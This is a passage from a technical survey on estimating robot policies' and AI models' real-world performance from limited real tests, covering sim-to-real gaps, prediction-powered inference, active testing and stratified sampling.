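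$$\sup_{s,\omega}\,\inf_v\,\|h(s,\omega)-G(s,v)\|\le\epsilon ,$$

which means that every real image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of some generated image for the same state. They then require the controller to be safe for all images within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the safety proof harder.

They draw the starting states at random and consider the worst case over the latent variables, so they need no distribution for the surroundings. If the proof succeeds for all 2,000 starting states in their sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that at least 97% of starting states are safe. This figure still depends on the assumption that every photograph lies within $\epsilon$ of a generated image. If 300 new random photographs all do, a tester can be 95% confident only that at least 99% of such photographs do.

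The experiments included a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. To adapt a generator trained on simulated streets for this car, Ma and colleagues used 400 photographs they had labelled by hand. The images again had only 8 by 16 grey pixels, but the generator now had ten latent variables. They list the low resolution and the small number of latent variables among the method's limitations.

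Two other methods avoid relying on a learned generator. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can guarantee how such a generator relates to reality. They train simple controllers that receive the true state instead of an image, then use paired runs to measure how far these controllers' behaviour differs from the image-based controller's. With 99 independent pairs, there is at least a 95% probability that the difference in a new pair will be no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. This guarantee holds only if the new pair comes from the same distribution as the 99, so a change in the surroundings can invalidate it.

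In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) instead calculate how each object in the picture moves when the state changes. For a robot arm with two links, they rotate the image of the upper link by its joint angle, then rotate the lower link and shift it to the end of the upper one. This gives reliable bounds on every pixel, as long as nothing else in the picture changes. They demonstrate the method on simulated textbook problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the rest of the picture is almost empty.

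### When an unlisted factor matters

An unlisted factor does not bias the estimate if it varies in the tests as it does in use. Testing at randomly chosen working minutes ensures this. The estimate is biased when the tests hold the factor at one value or sample its values at the wrong frequencies. By the total variation bound, leaving out values that occur in 5% of grasps can shift the average by at most 0.05, but the bound gives no useful limit if the tests always use a value that never occurs in the workplace.

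An object's weight is easy to miss because it does not appear in an image. Majumdar and colleagues name it as an example of what their method cannot detect. Weight affected the results in *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated tasks with the same tasks on a real arm. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object into a bin in nine of nine simulated runs but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to push away, which largely explained the low success rates on tasks with a bin.

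Over all its tasks, every policy did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When only one run in a pair succeeded, it was the simulated run in 57 cases and the real run in 10. Random errors would have been more evenly divided.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Many recent studies report a high correlation between simulated and real success rates, but the simulated average can still be wrong. If every simulated success rate were half the real one, the correlation would be 1, but the simulated average would be half the real average. The table shows results for two tasks from *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated copies of real scenes.

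| Task | Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| Stacking dishes | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Storing a marker | π0 | 48% | 4% |
| Storing a marker | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Storing a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.88 for the dishes and 0.92 for the marker, but the mean simulated success rate is too low by 47 percentage points for the dishes and 39 for the marker. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated rates as upper bounds on real ones. In these two tasks they would be closer to lower bounds, so the direction of the error depends on the simulator.

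*X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real success rates across tasks and concludes that its simulator is adequate for evaluating real performance. But when the task was to put glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. In another task, the success rates were similar, at 80% in simulation and 100% in reality, but the robot completed the task differently in simulation than in reality.

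Some simulators come closer to real success rates. In *WorldComposer* (2026), the simulated success rates of four policies on three tasks were close to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The simulated scenes were modelled on the real ones, so the result doesn't show how well the simulator would predict performance in a workplace that nobody had modelled.

Other simulators are neural networks that generate the robot's next camera image after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, the crowd-sourced real-robot evaluation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the simulators it used for comparison often overestimated success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high but correlated strongly with real ones. That test used 20 starting arrangements per task,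 all drawn from the simulator's training distribution, so it could not reveal errors in unfamiliar scenes.

Realistic images are not enough either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a comparison in which the visual quality of such simulators was only weakly to moderately related to their usefulness for robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends pairing simulated measurements with real ones, and warns that correlations are unstable when the policies being compared have similar real success rates.

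The evidence for image recognition is similar. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested methods that label every part of a street scene. The methods' average accuracy on artificially degraded photographs correlated very strongly with their accuracy on photographs of real adverse conditions. The study concludes that developers need not collect photographs of real conditions. This is reasonable for choosing between methods, but the correlation alone does not give the accuracy of any one method in real fog or at night. Some artificial effects were also poor substitutes for real ones.

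### Why text has no agreed coordinates

The factors behind an image are often physical quantities such as table height, which has a unit and an order, and which a tester can set to a value between any two others. Liao and colleagues mention that the wording of an instruction also varies in deployment, along with table height and camera viewpoint. But wording has no unit or order, and there is no instruction halfway between "pick up the block" and "open the drawer".

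Which texts are neighbours depends on how the distance between texts is defined. If distance is the number of changed words, "pick up the block" is only two words from "do not pick up the block" but has no words in common with "grab that cube". Measured by meaning, "grab that cube" is the closer of the two. A Lipschitz constant for a language model's score therefore depends on the chosen distance, and with a poor choice even a tiny step can turn success into failure.

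A language model can convert a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. But each model produces different embeddings, and most points between two embeddings do not correspond to any text a tester could try. The embedding may also miss information that matters for the task, as Anwar and colleagues' numerical task summaries did.

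A uniform distribution is also a poor default for high-dimensional inputs such as text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ sequences of ten words, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Spreading test points evenly over these sequences would reveal little about how a system handles real requests.

The averaging identity still works because it requires only groups and their frequencies. Suppose 70% of the instructions to a warehouse robot are short commands, 20% are longer requests and 10% contain spelling mistakes, and the robot carries out 90%, 80% and 50% of them correctly. Its average performance is 0.63 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.84. To estimate the three success rates, the tester has to draw real instructions at random from each group. Invented spelling mistakes may be easier or harder to understand than those workers make, and testing more invented examples will not correct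 any resulting error in the estimate.

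## Correcting predicted performance with random tests

A simulator or a fitted Gaussian process can predict a robot's score under thousands of conditions, but the average of those predictions may be wrong by an unknown amount. A few real tests can measure that error if the tester draws the test conditions at random from the deployment distribution. Adding the measured error to the average prediction gives an unbiased estimate of average performance, even if the predictions are poor. This technique, recently named prediction-powered inference, is closely related to the older method of control variates.

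### Adding the mean error

Let $\hat f(x)$ be the surrogate's predicted score under condition $x$. The tester draws $N$ conditions $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$ from $p(x)$ and only computes predictions for them. The tester then draws another $n$ conditions $x_1,\dots,x_n$, runs the robot under each, and records the scores $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(x'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

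The first term has expected value $\int \hat f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$ and the second has expected value $\mu-\int \hat f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$, so their sum has expected value $\mu$. This holds for any number of tests and any surrogate. If the surrogate predicts the same score everywhere, the estimate is the mean of the real scores.

Suppose a simulator predicts an average success rate of 0.70 over 10,000 random conditions. The robot succeeds in 82 of 100 real tests, and the simulator's average prediction for those 100 conditions is 0.69. The mean error is 0.82 − 0.69 = 0.13, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 + 0.13 = 0.83. This is slightly higher than the observed 0.82 because the tested conditions were, by the simulator's predictions, slightly harder than average. Correcting for a harder-than-average sample makes the estimate more accurate than the plain mean of the test results.

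The proof requires that the surrogate was not fitted to the same $n$ scores. A Gaussian process fitted without noise passes through every score used to fit it, so its errors there are all 0 and the correction disappears. The tester can instead use 50 of 100 trials to fit the surrogate and the other 50 to correct it. By the variance rule derived below, this gives a more precise estimate than averaging all 100 scores only if the correlation between predictions and scores exceeds 0.71. Cross-fitting allows every trial to be used for both fitting and correction. The tester splits the trials into, say, five groups and calculates the errors in each group using a surrogate fitted to the other four.

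### How many real tests a surrogate can save

If predictions take almost no time or money, $N$ can be so large that the first term has practically no variance. The variance of the estimate is then the variance of the errors divided by $n$:

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_{\hat f}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_{\hat f}}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_{\hat f}$ are the standard deviations of the scores and the predictions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The plain mean has variance $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so the correction makes the estimate worse if $\rho$ is below $\sigma_{\hat f}/(2\sigma_Y)$.

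A tester can prevent this by multiplying every prediction by a coefficient $c$. The estimate stays unbiased for any $c$ fixed in advance, because $c\hat f$ is just another surrogate. The variance becomes $(\sigma_Y^2+c^2\sigma_{\hat f}^2-2c\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_{\hat f})/n$, which is smallest at $c=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_{\hat f}$. Substituting this value gives

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2).$$

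With $\rho=0.7$, the factor is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so about half the real tests are enough. The table gives the number of real tests needed to match the accuracy of 100 real tests without a surrogate. Its last column assumes that scores and predictions have the same standard deviation.

| Correlation | Best coefficient | Coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
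| 0.7 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |

If the number of predictions is limited too, the factor is $1-\rho^2N/(N+n)$. With ten predictions for every real test, a correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.55 instead of 0.51.

Noise limits the correlation any surrogate can reach. For the robot with five conditions and an average success rate of 0.83, the result of a single grasp has variance 0.141, of which only 0.039 comes from differences between conditions. Even a surrogate that predicted all five success rates exactly would have $\rho^2=0.039/0.141=0.28$ and save 28% of the grasps. Larger savings require less noisy scores, such as partial credit or the average of several grasps under each condition.

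The same arithmetic applies when a language model grades another model's answers and people check only some of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an exact variance for any sample size. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, so it agrees with people 86% of the time. If the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, the corrected estimate with a coefficient of 1 needs only 13% fewer human checks than human grading alone. With the best coefficient, 0.56, it needs a third fewer.

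### Combining simulation with real trials

Badithela and colleagues used the correction in a method they call SureSim, which they tested on a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to generate a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They evaluated two policies. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. The second was π0, further trained to put seven kinds of object into a box.

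Each estimate used 60 randomly chosen trials, which the team ran both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 or 2,100 further simulations with other objects. The team repeated the random choice 100 times. To make simulated and real scores agree more closely, they gave partial credit, used the same random seed for both runs, and averaged 20 simulations from positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting position.

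| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of errors | Ratio of variances | $1-\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 2.07 | 1.00 |

SureSim uses a coefficient of 1, which was close to the best choice in the first two cases. Compared with confidence intervals from real trials alone, it saved over 25% of the real trials for the tomato policy and over 20% for π0. These savings are smaller than expected from the variances. Halving the variance should narrow an interval by about 28%, but the tomato policy's 90% interval narrowed by only 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The intervals are guaranteed for any sample size, so they must allow for errors absent from the sample. An error can also lie anywhere between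 −1 and 1, twice the range of a score.

In the third case, simulation didn't help. The team had left out the most difficult starting position, and π0's average score on the other three was 0.98. The simulator did not predict the little variation that remained, so subtracting its scores doubled the variance. A cautious version that combines the SureSim interval with one from real trials alone did no better than real trials alone.

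More simulations cannot compensate for too few real trials. When the team reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 runs, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000. The errors in the 60 real trials determined its remaining width.

The extra simulated objects came from public collections, not from the same source as the 120 real ones. The team removed kinds of object with no real counterpart and assumed that the rest were comparable. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the real objects' models and 0.772 on the extra ones. If this gap is due to a difference between the collections rather than chance, the corrected estimate for objects like the real ones is about 0.05 too low. This comparison needs only predictions, so a tester can always make it.

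The $1-\rho^2$ rule uses the correlation between one policy's real and simulated scores under the same conditions. Most published correlations for simulators instead compare average scores across policies or tasks. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly but not help predict which grasps a particular policy will miss, and so save no real trials.

Other groups used the same correction in 2026. MetaFine, a framework from a separate paper also called *Beyond Binary Success*, recreates real scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. *X4Val* (2026) removes the need to repeat each real trial in simulation. It trains a neural network to predict real scores and uses cross-fitting so the scarce real results can serve for both training and correction.

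### Active testing with importance weights

The real tests can be drawn with unequal probabilities. In active testing, the tester chooses which items to label from a fixed pool, such as 10,000 sentences that a language model has to classify. Computing the model's answers takes little effort, but an expert has to supply the correct labels. The tester samples items with a high expected loss more often, then uses importance weights to correct the resulting bias.

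Because the tester draws without replacement, the usual weights need an adjustment. Let $r$ be the probability of picking an item under uniform sampling from the items still in the pool, divided by the probability with which the tester actually picked it. With a pool of $N$ items and a budget of $M$ labels, the loss from the $m$-th draw receives the weight

$$\frac{(N-M)\,r+(M-m)}{N-m}.$$

Under uniform sampling, $r$ and every weight equal 1. With 1,000 items and 100 labels, the first item picked gets a weight of 0.55 if its probability of being picked was twice the uniform probability, and 9.1 if it was a tenth of the uniform probability.

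Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made this practical for large models. They gave a surrogate language model a few labelled examples and used its predictions, without further training, to estimate the loss on every item. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for evaluating the 70-billion-parameter version.

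Across four text-classification datasets, four set-ups of the tested model and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with uniform sampling was 32%, so the typical error fell by about 18%. The estimated quantity was the model's average logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, not its share of correct answers.

On film reviews, the method worked well with the smaller surrogate but failed when the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for evaluating itself. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 136 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, 67% were mislabelled, and removing all 136 solved the problem. The larger surrogate predicted a low loss for the mislabelled reviews, so the tester seldom picked them. When it did pick one, a large loss was multiplied by a large weight.

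A tester who runs the procedure once also needs an error bar. Berrada and colleagues resampled the weighted losses from a single run many times and measured how much their mean varied. The resulting nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time. In most cases, coverage rose to about 94% after the first 100 labels. Resampling ignores the dependence between successive draws, so these intervals have no theoretical guarantee.

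### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

Stratified sampling avoids extreme weights by dividing the conditions into groups, called strata, and sampling at random within each. If stratum $h$ has probability $W_h$ and its $n_h$ tests have a mean score of $\bar Y_h$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\mu=\sum_h W_h\,\bar Y_h,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\sum_h\frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h},$$

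where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of single scores in the stratum. One more test in stratum $h$ lowers the variance by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. The best division of a fixed budget makes this gain equal in all strata, so $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$. This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Suppose 80% of the robot's grasps are easy, with a success rate of 0.98, and 20% are hard, with a success rate of 0.5. The average success rate is 0.884. The standard deviations of single results are 0.14 and 0.5, so $W_h\sigma_h$ is 0.112 for the easy grasps and 0.100 for the hard ones. The table compares ways to use 100 tests.

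| Method | Easy grasps | Hard grasps | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | about 80 | about 20 | 0.032 |
| Strata in proportion to size | 80 | 20 | 0.026 |
| Neyman allocation | 53 | 47 | 0.021 |
| A poor guess | 90 | 10 | 0.034 |

The hard grasps receive more tests because their results vary more, not because the robot does worse there. If the robot failed every hard grasp, their standard deviation would be 0 and a few tests would be enough. The poor guess in the last row makes the estimate less accurate than one from random sampling, but does not bias it.

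Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the tester doesn't know before testing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate them with a smaller language model in four steps:

1. Have the small model answer every question in the pool ten times, and group answers that mean the same. The entropy of the groups measures the model's uncertainty. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.33 if nine do, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two.
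2. Put all questions with an entropy of 0 into one stratum and divide the rest into four strata of equal size by entropy.
3. For each stratum, average the share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group. Call this $p_h$ and allocate labels in proportion to $N_h\big(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\big)$, where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the stratum.
4. Draw the questions at random within each stratum, label the large model's answers, and weight the stratum means by size.

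The constant 0.75 prevents the allocation from relying too heavily on the small model. Since the square root never exceeds 0.5, the share of questions labelled in one stratum is at most about 1.7 times the share in another.

With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling, so the typical error was up to 15% lower. The method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels on four benchmarks, averaging 22.9%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same accuracy as 30 uniformly sampled ones when GPT-5.4 Nano guided the evaluation of GPT-5.4.

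On one benchmark, the team compared their allocation with an ideal one based on the true standard deviations. Averaged over five budgets, their allocation's squared error was 83.7% of that from uniform sampling, compared with 82.8% for the ideal allocation and 91.4% for sampling strata in proportion to their size. At 100 labels, their allocation appeared to do better than the ideal one, so differences of a few percentage points are probably due to chance.

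Liu and colleagues also adapted the importance-weighted method to longer generated answers, but it did no better than uniform sampling, even with their own measure of uncertainty. They attribute this to the weights. When the small model is confident about a question and the large one is not, the question has a low probability of selection and a large weight. In a stratified sample, such a question has the same weight as every other question in its stratum.

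Both methods estimate the average over a finite pool of prompts, and one of the benchmarks has only 198 questions. If the tester labelled all 198 and found an accuracy of 80%, the typical error in estimating accuracy on the wider population of such questions would still be 2.8 percentage points, assuming the 198 were a random sample. The error could be much larger if users ask different kinds of question. Liu and colleagues used only questions whose answers software can reduce to a standard form, because disagreement about how to grade free text would add further errors.

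### Estimates that are never corrected

Another approach is to report the average prediction and use real tests only to improve the surrogate. Bayesian quadrature does this, as does the method Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022). Their surrogate predicts the probability of each possible label for every image in the pool. They use these probabilities to calculate the classifier's expected loss on each image, then average the losses to get the estimate. They label images on which plausible versions of the surrogate disagree, giving more weight to disagreements that affect the estimated loss.

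Without the correction, the surrogate's average error stays in the estimate as bias. Whether to accept this bias depends on how many real tests are available. Suppose single scores have a variance of 0.16, and a surrogate has a correlation of 0.7 with them but an average error of 0.05. It then takes at least 33 real tests to bring the corrected estimate's typical error below 0.05.

This helps explain why the uncorrected method did well on ordinary image collections. Kossen and colleagues trained their surrogates on 40,000 labelled images and allowed at most 50 test labels. The uncorrected estimate was more accurate than random sampling and importance weighting, although it used no test labels.

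The results changed when the team left a whole class out of the training data. They trained a classifier and a surrogate on the same 2,000 handwritten digits, none of them sevens, and tested the classifier on a pool that included sevens. Without retraining of the surrogate, both the uncorrected and the importance-weighted estimates were poor for every labeling budget. The uncorrected method was again the most accurate when the team regularly retrained the surrogate on the new labels. Berrada and colleagues later found that the uncorrected method usually did much worse than importance weighting with their language-model surrogates, which took little compute. They never retrained these surrogates, so additional labels could not improve the uncorrected estimate.

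A second kind of uncorrected estimate uses the system's own confidence. An image classifier assigns a probability to its chosen answer, and if those probabilities were right, their average would equal the classifier's accuracy. But neural networks are usually overconfident. One standard adjustment divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on a labelled validation set. The tester then applies the same constant to unlabelled images from the new workplace.

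In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) choose a separate constant for each class because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, also averages several such estimates. On three image-classification tasks with 197 changes of conditions, including photographs of skin lesions from other hospitals, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method.

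The errors were much larger when the new images came only from the two rarest classes. Using a separate constant for each class reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, still too large to support a deployment decision. Li and colleagues state that unlabelled data cannot in general determine performance without an assumption linking confidence to correctness in the new setting. When conditions change severely, they recommend labelling a small test sample. Labelling 50 randomly chosen images gives an estimate with a typical error of at most 7 points, which is enough to reveal an error of 22. The tester can also use the confidences as the predictions $\hat f(x)$ in the corrected estimate. Misleading confidences then make the estimate somewhat less accurate but do not bias it.

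### Small samples, rare failures and the wrong conditions

With few tests, the tester doesn't know how much the surrogate helps. If 20 pairs of real and predicted scores show a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.37 to 0.87. The surrogate could therefore reduce the number of real tests needed by 14% to 76%. Choosing the coefficient $c$ from the same 20 pairs also introduces a small bias and leads the tester to underestimate the remaining variance.

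Badithela and colleagues examined this problem using artificial data with a known true average, with 100 pairs and up to 10,000 extra predictions. Control-variate intervals with an estimated coefficient were sometimes narrower than SureSim's. Where this happened at lower confidence levels, the intervals missed the true average more often than their stated confidence allowed, and the problem grew as the team added predictions. A tester with real data could not tell whether a narrow interval was unreliable.

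The correction may not account for rare failures. If a robot fails in one condition in 1,000 and the surrogate predicts success there, a hundred random tests will probably miss the failure, and the correction will leave it out. If simulation and reality agree in all of 60 success-or-failure trials, the trials show only, with 95% confidence, that the two disagree in less than 5% of conditions. That limit is useful for an average near 0.8, but too loose for a robot that has to succeed 99.9% of the time.

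The real tests must also come from the workplace. In the earlier example, glare in 30% of the images lowers the robot's average performance from 0.90 to 0.69. If neither the simulator nor the laboratory has any glare, its success rate will be about 0.90 in both. The measured error is then close to 0, so the correction leaves the estimate at about 0.90.
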